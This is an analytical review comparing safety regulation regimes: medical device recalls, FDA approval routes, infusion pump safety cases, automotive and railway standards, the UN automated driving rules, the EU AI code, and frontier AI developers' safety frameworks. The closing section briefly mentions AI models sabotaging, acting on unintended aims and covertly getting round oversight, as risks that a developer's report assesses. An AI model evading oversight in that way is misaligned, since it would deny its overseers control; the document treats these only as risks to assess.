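Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new cardiovascular, orthopaedic and neurological devices that entered the European market between 2005 and 2010. By January 2016, 27% of those approved first in the EU (62 of 232) had had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of those approved first in the United States (11 of 77). After adjustment for factors such as device type and company size, devices approved first in the EU had alerts or recalls at about 2.9 times the rate of those approved first in the United States. The 95% confidence interval for this hazard ratio is 1.4 to 6.2, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

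EU device laws at the time followed the New Approach, with harmonised standards and notified bodies. The strictest US route also required a clinical trial. According to TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, devices on this route reached the US market a median of 36 months after the European one, compared with one month for devices on the lighter route. The study therefore compares requiring more clinical evidence before sale with requiring less. It provides little evidence about the standards themselves, since a regulator can keep them and also require a trial.

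The main confounder is that companies choose where to apply first. A company with weak evidence has a reason to start in Europe, so its devices might have had more problems under any regime. Devices approved first in the United States may also have had some early faults fixed before they reached Europe. The 232 devices include 103 that never gained US approval during the study, which the adjusted figure treats as a separate group but the raw percentages do not. If the FDA kept some of these out because they were unsafe, the difference they make to the raw percentages is partly an effect of its rules, not just error.

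By contrast, a Boston Consulting Group report for AdvaMed, a device makers' trade association, found about 21 serious recalls a year in both Europe and the United States, according to FDAnews' *Skeptics Question Report That Claims EU, US Recall Parity*. Sidney Wolfe of the consumer group Public Citizen objected that one of its assumptions rested only on conversations with EU officials. Equal totals would also mean little unless both markets had similar numbers of devices and the same ways of reporting problems.

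Reporting can change quickly even within one country. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review, describes a study of British safety notices. Manufacturers sent out 62 notices in 2006 and 757 in 2010, while the regulator's own alerts stayed between 73 and 100 a year. Manufacturers had probably started reporting more, since devices could hardly have become 12 times as dangerous in four years. The researchers also asked the makers of 192 devices for details such as the clinical data behind their approval, and only four supplied them.

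### The two American routes

The FDA has two main routes to market for medical devices. Premarket approval, for high-risk devices such as implantable pacemakers, requires clinical testing and inspections. The 510(k) route, for moderate-risk devices, requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and laboratory tests are often enough.

In *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process*, Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) examined the 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 that the FDA considered most dangerous. Eighty of the devices (71%) came through the 510(k) route, 21 (19%) came through premarket approval, and eight were exempt from review. They concluded that the approval process needed reform.

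Their figures cover only recalled devices, so they do not show which route is riskier. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, also counted devices that were not recalled. They took every device that came to market through either route from 2008 to 2017 and followed it until the end of 2019.

| | 510(k) | Premarket approval |
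|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Share of all recalled devices | 97% | 3% |
| Chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Chance of a class I recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

Nearly all recalls involved devices cleared through the 510(k) route because 99% of devices took that route. Compared with a 510(k) device, a device with premarket approval had 2.7 times the hazard of a recall and 7.3 times the hazard of a class I recall.

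This does not mean that clinical trials make devices more dangerous, because the FDA sends the riskiest devices down the stricter route and often watches them more closely afterwards. Epidemiologists call a similar problem confounding by indication, in which patients on the strongest drug may do worst because they were the sickest to begin with. Without the stricter route, the same pacemakers might have failed even more often.

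The result also depends on what counts as a device. An earlier study by Somberg and colleagues found nearly 6,000 devices with premarket approval and a 0.45% chance of a class I recall. Dubin and colleagues, who suspect that study counted later modifications as separate devices, counted only the original approvals. They found far fewer devices and a risk about 13 times as high.

A 2026 study by Mooghali and colleagues avoids part of this problem by looking only at devices with premarket approval. Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, reports that the study covered 193 high-risk devices for treatment approved from 2014 to 2023. By July 2025, 35% had had a serious recall and 10% a class I recall. Class I recalls affected 33% of devices whose main study had no control group, but only 6% of those whose main study had a control group treated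 at the same time. Other features of the main studies had no significant link to recalls.

That difference fits the view that better evidence before sale leads to safer devices. However, the devices tested without a control group may have been those for which a controlled trial was hardest to run, such as life-supporting devices, which also had more recalls. Devices that the FDA required to be studied further after approval also had more serious recalls (40% against 23%). The FDA may have ordered those studies because it was already worried, or the studies may have found faults that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

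The median time from approval to recall was 2.6 years, while the main studies typically followed patients for six to nine months, so even a good trial can end before a fault appears. But 72% of recalls had causes that predated approval, most often in the design, and better engineering analysis might have caught some of them.

Recalls are also a poor measure of harm. Dubin and colleagues point out that a metal hip implant did far more damage to public health than a surgical stapler, although the stapler's recall was put in a more serious class (class I) than the hip's (class II). The maker of Essure, a sterilisation implant with major safety concerns, withdrew it without a formal recall.

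### AI-enabled devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examines whether makers recall AI devices more often when the devices have not been clinically validated, meaning tested on patients or patient data. Nearly all such devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which does not require new tests on people. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines the same question with a different statistical method.

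| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI devices in the sample | 950 | 903 |
| End of the period studied | November 2024 | August 2024 |
| Devices with a recall | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Link with clinical evidence | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high without reported validation | Recalls of 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one |
| Another strong predictor | Stock-market-listed maker: odds 5.9 times as high | Software combined with a physical device: hazard 4.5 times as high |

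The two samples come from the same FDA list and largely overlap, so the second study does not independently confirm the first. The second study also found a weaker link after adjustment. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, Ren and colleagues estimate a 4.9% chance of a recall in the first year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily. Devices missing this information had a hazard ratio of 1.39, with a range from 0.84 to 3.52. That range includes 1, which would mean no difference, but the researchers still counted the result as evidence of higher risk because they required only an 80% probability.

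But the model adjusts for whether users or manufacturers had already reported problems with a device, which may hide part of the effect. If poor testing causes problems that lead to a recall, then comparing only devices with similar problems leaves out some of the harm that poor testing did.

The number of devices in use is probably a larger confounder. Listed companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' sample but accounted for 92% of recalls and 99% of recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another explanation is that large companies sell more devices, so more doctors could notice a fault. Neither study adjusts for the number of devices in use. Some recalls may also have nothing to do with AI, since makers recalled 12% of devices that combined software with hardware but only 2% of standalone software.

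The finding about timing is firmer. Of the 182 recall events that Lee and colleagues counted, 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate they give for all 510(k) devices. They also calculated recall rates that allow for many AI devices being recent, which leaves less time for late recalls. By this measure, 3.4% of devices had a recall within one year and 8.2% within five, so about two-fifths of the five-year risk fell in the first year. Most of the recalls, 109 of the 182, concerned diagnostic or measurement errors. Tests before sale had evidently missed faults that appeared soon after doctors began using the devices.

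Software makers can also fix faults without a recall. A 2026 analysis cited in *From model failure to system harm* (2026) found that 45% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received a new software version. Lee and colleagues counted updates only if makers had labelled them as recalls. A low recall rate may therefore mean that a program works well, or only that its maker can fix it quickly without a recall.

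### Infusion pumps as a natural experiment

The FDA's treatment of infusion pumps comes closest to a test of safety cases. According to the FDA's *White Paper* (2010), the agency received about 56,000 reports of problems with these pumps, including injuries and deaths, from 2005 to 2009. Manufacturers carried out 87 recalls, 14 of them class I and 70 class II. Software defects were among the most common problems. One pump sometimes registered a single press of the zero key as two, so a nurse who entered 10 could have set it to 100.

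The FDA had dealt with such failures case by case, but similar ones kept happening. In April 2010 it published draft guidance that asked makers for a safety case when they applied for 510(k) clearance. It issued the final guidance in December 2014, and its stated aim was to reduce recalls and injuries. Rushby describes the safety case as a requirement, but the guidance only recommends it, and makers may use another approach that satisfies the law.

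In August 2010, Medtech Insight's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* reported that the FDA considered makers' early attempts at assurance cases largely unsuccessful. The agency ran a pilot with 30 applications submitted between April 2010 and August 2012. FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* says that makers took longer to answer the agency's questions, but that more pumps gained clearance and fewer makers withdrew their applications. The FDA's review time did not change significantly.

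These results concern regulatory paperwork and do not measure harm to patients. More clearances could mean that makers designed better pumps, or that they became better at persuading reviewers. The second explanation would fit Leveson's worry about confirmation bias.

Nobody appears to have published a study that compares the safety of pumps before and after the change. The nearest substitute is *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2019), which classifies the causes of 70 class I recalls from 2001 to 2017. It does not test the guidance, but it shows when the recalls happened. They peaked in 2013, and 53% of them fell between 2012 and 2015, after which they declined. Those four years averaged about nine recalls a year, compared with about three a year in the FDA's figures for 2005 to 2009.

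Neither the rise in recalls before 2013 nor the decline afterwards is good evidence for or against safety cases. In November 2011 the FDA began inspecting all 20 registered makers of infusion pumps, which could have exposed old faults and caused a burst of recalls. Most pumps in use at the time were probably older than the guidance, since hospitals and other care providers already had more than two million in 2006, so a recall in 2013 may well have involved a pump that never had a safety case.

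*Sustained Reduction in Intravenous Pump Turnaround Time Using Lean Methodology*, a paper about pump repairs at a hospital, reports that infusion pumps accounted for 10 of 32 FDA device recalls in 2020. MedDeviceGuide, a website for the device industry, counts 11 class I recall events in 2014 and 27 in both 2020 and 2025. Its totals include implanted pumps, which the guidance does not cover, and it may count events differently from Gao and colleagues. Still, these numbers are hard to reconcile with a large and lasting improvement.

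FDA reviewer Richard Chapman (2015) showed in *The Role of Evidence in the Review of Infusion Pumps* that the guidance asks for some information "in addition to evidence of conformity" with standards. Even a clear result for pumps could therefore show only whether adding a safety case to standards helps, not which of the two works better alone.

### The dispute over offshore oil

In her 2011 paper against safety cases, Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases and goal-based rules had "experienced much higher accident rates", and gave offshore oil as an example. Wilkinson replied that she had cited no source and that published North Sea data did not support the claim.

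Wilkinson is right that the claim needs a source, and it also needs a comparison. If Leveson meant that offshore oil has more accidents than other industries, that could be true without being evidence about whether safety cases work. Drilling for oil and gas at sea is dangerous under any rules, and Britain introduced offshore safety cases because of a disaster. The same reasoning would make the FDA's strictest route look harmful, since that route handles the riskiest devices.

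The data Wilkinson cites cannot show that safety cases worked. The data begin in the late 1990s, several years after the offshore regime started, so they include no earlier period for comparison. He also acknowledges that major disasters are too rare for reliable statistics, and that researchers struggle to separate the effect of safety cases from that of everything else that changed.

He also warns against using ordinary workplace injuries as a substitute, because they do not track the risk of a major accident. A platform can have few falls and crushed fingers and still be close to an explosion. This weakens one of the best figures on his own side, the drop of more than 75% in reportable British offshore accidents that Rushby cites, to the extent that those accidents were ordinary injuries.

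Hydrocarbon releases (leaks of oil or gas) would be a better measure, because a leak can lead directly to a fire or explosion and leaks are common enough to count. British figures from after 1992 can show whether leaks became rarer while operators worked under safety cases. A steady fall would be hard to reconcile with the idea that safety cases make platforms more dangerous.

A fall in leaks from oil and gas platforms since 1992 would not show that safety cases caused the improvement, because the figures start at about the same time as the safety case regime. The number of leaks also depends on how many installations are running, how old they are and how much oil and gas they handle. If operators have to report smaller leaks than before, the count can rise even as platforms become safer. Researchers would need the number of leaks above a fixed size per installation, from before and after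 the regime began, and similar figures from a country that kept its old rules.

Wilkinson's other evidence is a 2003 literature review by the Vectra Group on the British regime. It found good support for the claim that safety cases improved the identification and control of hazards, and some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. Opinions on safety culture were mixed, though mostly positive, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. The review supports Wilkinson on how companies work, but it doesn't establish whether safety cases lowered the accident rate. Britain's offshore rules also combine both approaches, because Lord Cullen recommended keeping some prescriptive rules alongside safety cases.

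### What a better comparison would need

A regulator could learn more by introducing safety cases in stages. For example, it could choose at random which kinds of hospital device need them first, and inspect all makers equally often in the meantime. Otherwise, the group inspected more often may look less safe only because inspectors find more of its faults. The regulator would also need to know how many of each device hospitals use, and to measure failures without relying on makers to report them.

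Researchers could compare recall rates for infusion pumps by clearance date, and against similar devices that needed no safety case, although it is too late to assign the requirement at random. Suppose that 10% of pumps cleared before 2010 had a class I recall within five years, compared with 7% of those cleared with a safety case. If the rate for patient monitors, which needed no safety case, fell from 10% to 8% over the same period, then two points of the three-point fall for pumps probably had some other cause.

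Such a study would need a large number of devices. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two recall rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly this many devices in each group:

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For rates of 10% and 7%, this gives about 1,350 devices per group, or 2,700 in total, before adding any monitors. In Dubin and colleagues' data, the FDA cleared only 2,670 general hospital devices of all kinds, including infusion pumps, through the 510(k) route in ten years. Of these, 1.2% had a class I recall, and at rates that low a study would need even more devices to detect the same proportional improvement.

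Researchers would therefore do better to count events that are more frequent than serious recalls, such as false alarms, unexpected shutdowns and wrong doses. Many pumps keep an electronic log, so hospitals could count these events per thousand hours of use and compare pumps with and without a safety case within a year or two.

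## Rules that require both a standard and a safety case

The FDA's guidance on infusion pumps recommends a safety case on top of evidence that the pump meets the relevant standards. Railways and car makers have combined the two for longer, and newer rules for self-driving vehicles and general-purpose AI models do something similar. These rules differ mainly in what they set for everyone and what they leave each developer to argue.

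| Rule | What it fixes for everyone | What the developer has to argue |
|---|---|---|
| EN 50129 (railway signalling) | Safety levels, development techniques and the parts of the safety case | That this system is safe enough for this use |
| ISO 26262 (electronics in cars) | The development process and a method for rating hazards | That the resulting documents show the system to be safe |
| UL 4600 (self-driving vehicles) | The topics to cover | How it has dealt with each topic, and why that is enough |
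| UN rules on automated driving | General driving requirements, an audited management system and incident reporting | That the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk where it is meant to drive |
| EU Code of Practice (general-purpose AI) | Four risks to assess, the steps for assessing them and the contents of the reports | That the remaining risks are acceptable under criteria it sets itself |

### Railway signalling and car electronics

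EN 50129, the European standard for electronic railway signalling, requires a safety case with six parts: a definition of the system, a quality management report, a safety management report, a technical report, references to the safety cases of other systems it relies on, and a conclusion. The technical report must explain why the system works correctly, what happens when a component fails, and which conditions operators must observe. The standard also lists development techniques for each of its four safety levels, and developers must justify leaving out any that are highly recommended.

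Under EN 50129, a company can write a safety case for a product, a type of use or a single installation. A maker of train detectors can argue once that its detector is safe under stated conditions, and the engineers at each station then only have to show that the station meets those conditions. This saves work and lets reviewers compare similar cases, which Maibaum and colleagues thought was too difficult with safety cases.

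The arrangement fails if the product has no safety case, as happened with GEST on the Cambrian line. A fixed structure makes this gap easier to see, but someone still has to insist that the supplier fill it.

ISO 26262 is the main standard for functional safety in cars, meaning freedom from unreasonable risk caused by faults in electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in situations where that could happen, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. The combined rating determines how strict the development process has to be. The company then compiles its plans, analyses and test results into a safety case.

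The standard provides the rating method, but the company has to choose the ratings. For example, it must judge whether a driver could avoid the harm. Boeing made a similar judgement about how fast pilots would respond to MCAS, and got it wrong. A fixed method lets a reviewer see these judgements, but it doesn't ensure that they are correct.

A complete safety case under ISO 26262 also does not show that a car is safe overall. If a camera works as designed but the braking software does not recognise a person in a wheelchair, the system has no fault as ISO 26262 defines it. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers such shortcomings.

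### Required topics and required solutions

UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and lists topics for the case to address. Some topics are mandatory, and a developer can leave out others if it gives a reason. The standard doesn't prescribe the answers, so it sets no minimum number of test miles and requires no particular sensor.

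A rule can require developers to address a topic, such as driving in fog, without prescribing a solution. A rule that prescribed a solution might require a radar with a range of 150 metres, which an inspector could measure. A rule that prescribed only the topic would require the developer to explain how its vehicle avoids people it cannot see from far away. One company might install a better radar, another might make its vehicle slow down, and a third might not let its vehicle drive in fog. The third company would still have to show that the vehicle recognises fog in time to stop somewhere safe.

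The two kinds of rule also fail in different ways. If the committee prescribes a bad radar, every company has to install it. If the committee leaves fog off a list of topics, a careful company can still deal with fog. But a list of topics needs better assessors, because an inspector can check a radar much more easily than an explanation.

A list of hazards makes a company less likely to omit one, but doesn't stop it from recording a hazard and then underrating it, as Boeing did. UL 4600 deals with this partly by requiring an independent assessment. It also requires developers to choose measurements that would show if a claim in the safety case was false once the vehicle is on the road. For example, a company that claims its vehicles rarely brake hard for no reason has to state what rate would be too high and keep counting how often it happens.

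### The UN rules on automated driving

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body where governments agree common vehicle rules, adopted rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026 (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). Delegates passed identical sets of rules in two votes because two international agreements with different members govern vehicle regulations (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*).

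UN Regulation No. 185, which falls under a 1958 agreement, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the agreement's 62 parties of the draft on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. At least 13 parties would have to object by the end of January 2027 to block it, which is unlikely because the parties that voted in June approved it unanimously.

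Global Technical Regulation No. 26, the version of the rules under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, lets each country decide whether to put them into national law. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, says the United States almost certainly will not. American law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, while the UN text relies on general requirements, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The US road safety regulator is instead updating its voluntary guidance and has proposed safety cases as one of the topics.

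The safety case is central to the UN rules. As Sidley describes the draft, the manufacturer has to present claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The case must show that the manufacturer has:

- defined its safety objectives;
- identified the hazards and reduced the risk from them;
- tested the system enough for the conditions in which it is meant to drive, including the types of road, speeds, weather and lighting.

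The evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the manufacturer must show that its simulations are credible. The approval authority can ask for demonstrations or further tests.

The audit examines the manufacturer, which must run a safety management system covering development, production, deployment and the period after deployment. Both internal and external auditors must check this system periodically. The manufacturer must also monitor its vehicles on the road, investigate safety problems and report them to the authorities. Each vehicle carries a recorder for safety data. The management system is the process standard, and the safety case must show that the process produced a safe vehicle.

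The rules compare the system with a competent and careful human driver, but Sidley points out that they set no numerical thresholds. Testing alone could hardly prove before sale that a system met such a threshold. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so by the rule of three a system would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

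Without pass marks, a lot depends on the authority that reviews the case. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks, so a manufacturer has a reason to apply wherever the review is least demanding. Switzerland asked whether the draft's provisions on authorities' competence also applied to countries that receive approved vehicles, and Britain answered that they applied only to the authority that grants the approval. Small countries therefore don't have to build expertise they would rarely use, but a weak review in one country affects all the others.

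At first, the authorities will have little agreed guidance. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that the document meant to harmonise their interpretations is not due for a vote until March 2027, after the regulation should take effect. According to a British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), some of the regulation's requirements have no matching assessment provision, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement.

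Some new systems pose a harder problem because they use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from recognising objects to choosing a path. Japan has warned in a paper that people can see little of how such a model reaches its decisions, which makes it difficult to reproduce its behaviour or find the cause of an accident. A safety argument that divides driving into perception, planning and control would not match how such a system works.

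Some governments want more detailed rules alongside the safety case. China told the UN working party that its national rules would follow the UN draft but add more detailed provisions. The EU's existing approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, already set performance requirements and tests, and also require the manufacturer to document that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The stated reason for requiring both is the complexity of these systems.

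### The EU's code for general-purpose models

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security for models with systemic risk. The chapter requires companies to write two main documents, a framework and a model report. The framework describes how the company will assess and reduce risks in all such models, including its criteria for judging a risk acceptable. The model report applies the framework to one model and gives the reasons for releasing it.

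Developers must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other risks. For each risk, the developer describes how it could cause harm, tests the model, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. For this decision, the developer defines measurable risk tiers, usually by what the model can do, and adds a safety margin for errors in its tests and for changes after release. If a risk is not acceptable, the developer must reduce it or withhold the model.

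The model report contains most of what a safety case does:

| Element of a safety case | What the code requires |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The systemic risks from the model are acceptable |
| Context | A description of the model, how it behaves and how people are expected to use it |
| Hazards | The four named risks and any others the developer identifies |
| Criteria for acceptable risk | Tiers and margins that the developer sets and justifies |
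| Argument | A detailed justification, with no required structure |
| Evidence | Test results, risk estimates, descriptions of safeguards and any reports by outside evaluators |
| Defeaters | Foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold |
| Independent review | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; the AI Office receives the report but does not approve the model |
| Updates | When something materially undermines the justification, and generally every six months for a company's most capable models |

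The rules differ most from a safety case in the argument they require. A developer must justify its conclusion in detail, but it does not have to break the conclusion into sub-claims or explain why each test result supports the relevant claim. It could report a low score on hacking exercises, state that the risk is acceptable and leave the AI Office to work out how the score supports that conclusion.

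The code's nearest equivalent to defeaters is also narrower. A developer might write that its justification would fail if somebody stole the model's weights, which is a useful warning about the future. A reviewer of a safety case would also want to know about existing doubts, such as whether the testers brought out the model's full ability. The code has separate rules on how thoroughly to test, but it does not require the developer to look for doubts about every step of its justification.

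The code is more prescriptive about who does the work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the management works. The developer must describe in its framework who holds these responsibilities, and give those people enough money, staff, information and computing power. But an assurance team inside the company answers to the managers who want to release the model.

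### What the AI Office can enforce

The code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, but the European Parliament notes that only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. Signatories still have a good argument in a dispute, because the Commission and the member states formally assessed the code as adequate in August 2025.

The list of signatories the Commission published that month included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers were not on the list. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties as those that do.

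The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026 and exercises them through the AI Office. The Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask for access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

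The Office can use these powers to enforce the Act's duties, but not the code itself. If a signatory writes a poor model report, the Office cannot fine the company simply for breaking a promise in the code. It has to find a breach of the Act, such as a failure to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and it must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

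The Office does not have to approve a model before release, and a developer can sometimes submit its full report up to 15 working days afterwards. The arrangement therefore includes the contents of a safety case but not the usual acceptance step, in which someone outside the company can reject it. A later recall can partly make up for this, but only if the model's weights have not already spread.

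### Whether the combination works

Kelly, who favours combining compliance with argument, uses five principles to identify where confidence in software is gained or lost. The first four are that developers should define what the software must do to be safe, preserve that intent as they add detail, show that the software does it, and deal with hazards that their own design introduces. The fifth is that confidence in all this should match the risk. A standard can provide methods for the first four, because the same tasks come up in every project. The safety case must address whether the results justify enough confidence in a particular system, and Kelly wants developers to focus it on doubts about this.

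Developers can also use explicit arguments to show that they have followed a standard, as Graydon, Habli and colleagues (2012) propose in *Arguing Conformance*. This would help with the AI Act's vaguer requirements. If a standard requires training data to represent the people who will use a product, two inspectors could disagree about whether a set of CVs does. A short argument would show them which comparison the company made and why it thought that comparison was right.

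Rules could also divide the work between standards and safety cases by novelty, because prescribed methods suit fields that change slowly, as Rushby notes in *Scientific Certification*. A company could follow a standard for its access controls and incident reports, and write a safety case for the abilities its previous model lacked.

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) makes the most detailed proposal for frontier models. Developers' own safety policies set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, but often define them loosely. OpenAI's policy at the time, for instance, referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with dangerous weapons, which two observers could read differently. Pistillo wants standards bodies to define "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills that a dangerous ability requires. For a model that attacks computer networks, one such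 skill might be moving from one machine to another without human help.

All developers would then test for the same skills, and each would use a safety case to explain why its model lacks them or why its safeguards are enough. This would make their results comparable. The EU's final code only partly achieves this, because it requires measurable tiers but lets each developer define its own.

Pistillo discusses several objections, including that experts may not agree on the list of skills and that a formal standard would take years. Pistillo suggests starting with the skills experts agree on, through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and turning the result into a formal standard later. This would be faster, but the companies would write the first version of the test they have to pass.

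Another objection is that safety cases for AI may never justify much confidence, and some researchers already consider them a failed experiment. Pistillo replies that even an imperfect safety case makes a decision easier to examine, and proposes to phase in the rule that release depends on one. This is sensible, although a company that releases its model regardless of what its safety case concludes has little reason to write one that is critical of the model.

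Critics of combining the approaches worry that developers will stop thinking about the argument once a standard fixes its structure. Chowdhury, Lin and colleagues support templates, but their *Principles for Systematic Development of an Assurance Case Template from ISO 26262* shows how this could happen. They count 519 requirements in the standard and convert them into claims. The step in which engineers define the product becomes the claim that the product "is defined". For adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front, six of the claims are that the company has adequately described such things as the function, the legal requirements and the assumptions.

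An engineer could reuse all six claims for another product by changing the product's name. The claims are about documents, so they could all be true of a cruise control that brakes too late. A template made this way mostly restates the standard as an argument, so it has the same gaps as the standard.

But one part of the same template is difficult to fill in without thinking. Wherever the argument depends on a complete list of hazards, the developer must also argue that the search was thorough, that the results make further hazards unlikely, and that the people who searched were competent. Chowdhury and colleagues say that this requirement applies to only a small part of the standard but has a large effect. They also want companies to write the template, including criteria for acceptable evidence, before they build the product. A company that has set those criteria in advance will find it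 harder to explain away a bad result.

The critics are therefore right about templates that fix a safety case's conclusions. Such templates make cases harder to compare and easier to manipulate, because the developer only has to find a document to attach to each conclusion. Fixed topics, shared tests and pass marks set in advance have the opposite effect. The UN rules and the EU code mostly avoid fixed conclusions, but neither gives reviewers many shared tests or pass marks.

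Common measurements for driving are starting to appear. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research to the UN working group on signals that could warn of danger before anyone is hurt. The research used records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle in front separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. If every manufacturer reported such a measure in the same way, an authority could check one company's safety case against the others' records.

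## What AI developers' safety reports and incidents show

Frontier AI developers began publishing safety policies in 2023, two years before the EU finished its code of practice, and some now also publish risk assessments. These documents show what companies write when they can choose the form of their safety arguments. Outside reviewers have examined some of these arguments, and several incidents in 2026 tested claims the companies had relied on.

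### How the safety frameworks score

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which capabilities trigger extra safeguards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues rated all twelve for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

The raters used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under these, a company should state how much risk it will accept. It should then choose one measurable sign that a model has become dangerous and another that the safeguards work, and set a threshold for each. If a model reaches the first threshold, the safeguards must reach the second, or the company pauses. The raters supported each of their 780 scores with quotations and reasons, so a company can dispute them individually.

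Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

| Group of criteria | Median score | Score from copying every rival's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

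The gap is widest for governance, perhaps because companies can borrow methods such as internal audit from other industries. Even so, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Even the best policies left out most of risk analysis, which suggests that it is a harder problem.

Every company scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk. Many policies use words like "severe" without tying them to a measurable condition, and some measure risk against what competitors do, which would let the whole industry lower its standards together. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for risks not yet identified. A safety case built on such a policy would have a vague top claim and an incomplete list of hazards.

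The scores measure what companies promise in writing, and a company may do more or less than that. One of the raters, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the earlier proposal that the benchmark comes from, so the comparison between companies is more useful than the percentages.

Vague promises may also be legally convenient, because a promise to act "as appropriate" is hard to violate. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework.

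### What the policies promise about safety cases

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their frameworks, as Feakins and colleagues note. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework provides for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework asks for separate reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, which an internal group reviews. All three companies decide for themselves whether the argument is good enough.

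Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, introduced regular risk reports, with rules on their contents, publication and external review. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, says the company also dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic turned some safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that some commitments only make sense if competitors match them. GovAI adds that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

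Anthropic therefore promised to explain more while making weaker commitments. In nuclear power, a safety case matters because the operator needs the regulator to accept it, whereas an unconvincing risk report has no comparable automatic consequence.

### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

In October 2025, Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which put the risk of harmful autonomous actions by the company's models at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the first full report in February 2026 and the second in August.

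Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had on 15 July. It deals with three risks: misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend), automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Cyberattacks, which the EU code requires developers to assess, are not among them, although Anthropic tests models for hacking skills before release.

The section on misalignment is the closest to a safety case. It rests on eight claims:

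| | Claim |
|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to get round oversight unnoticed) |
| 2 | The expected harm from known misalignment is low |
| 3 | Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely |
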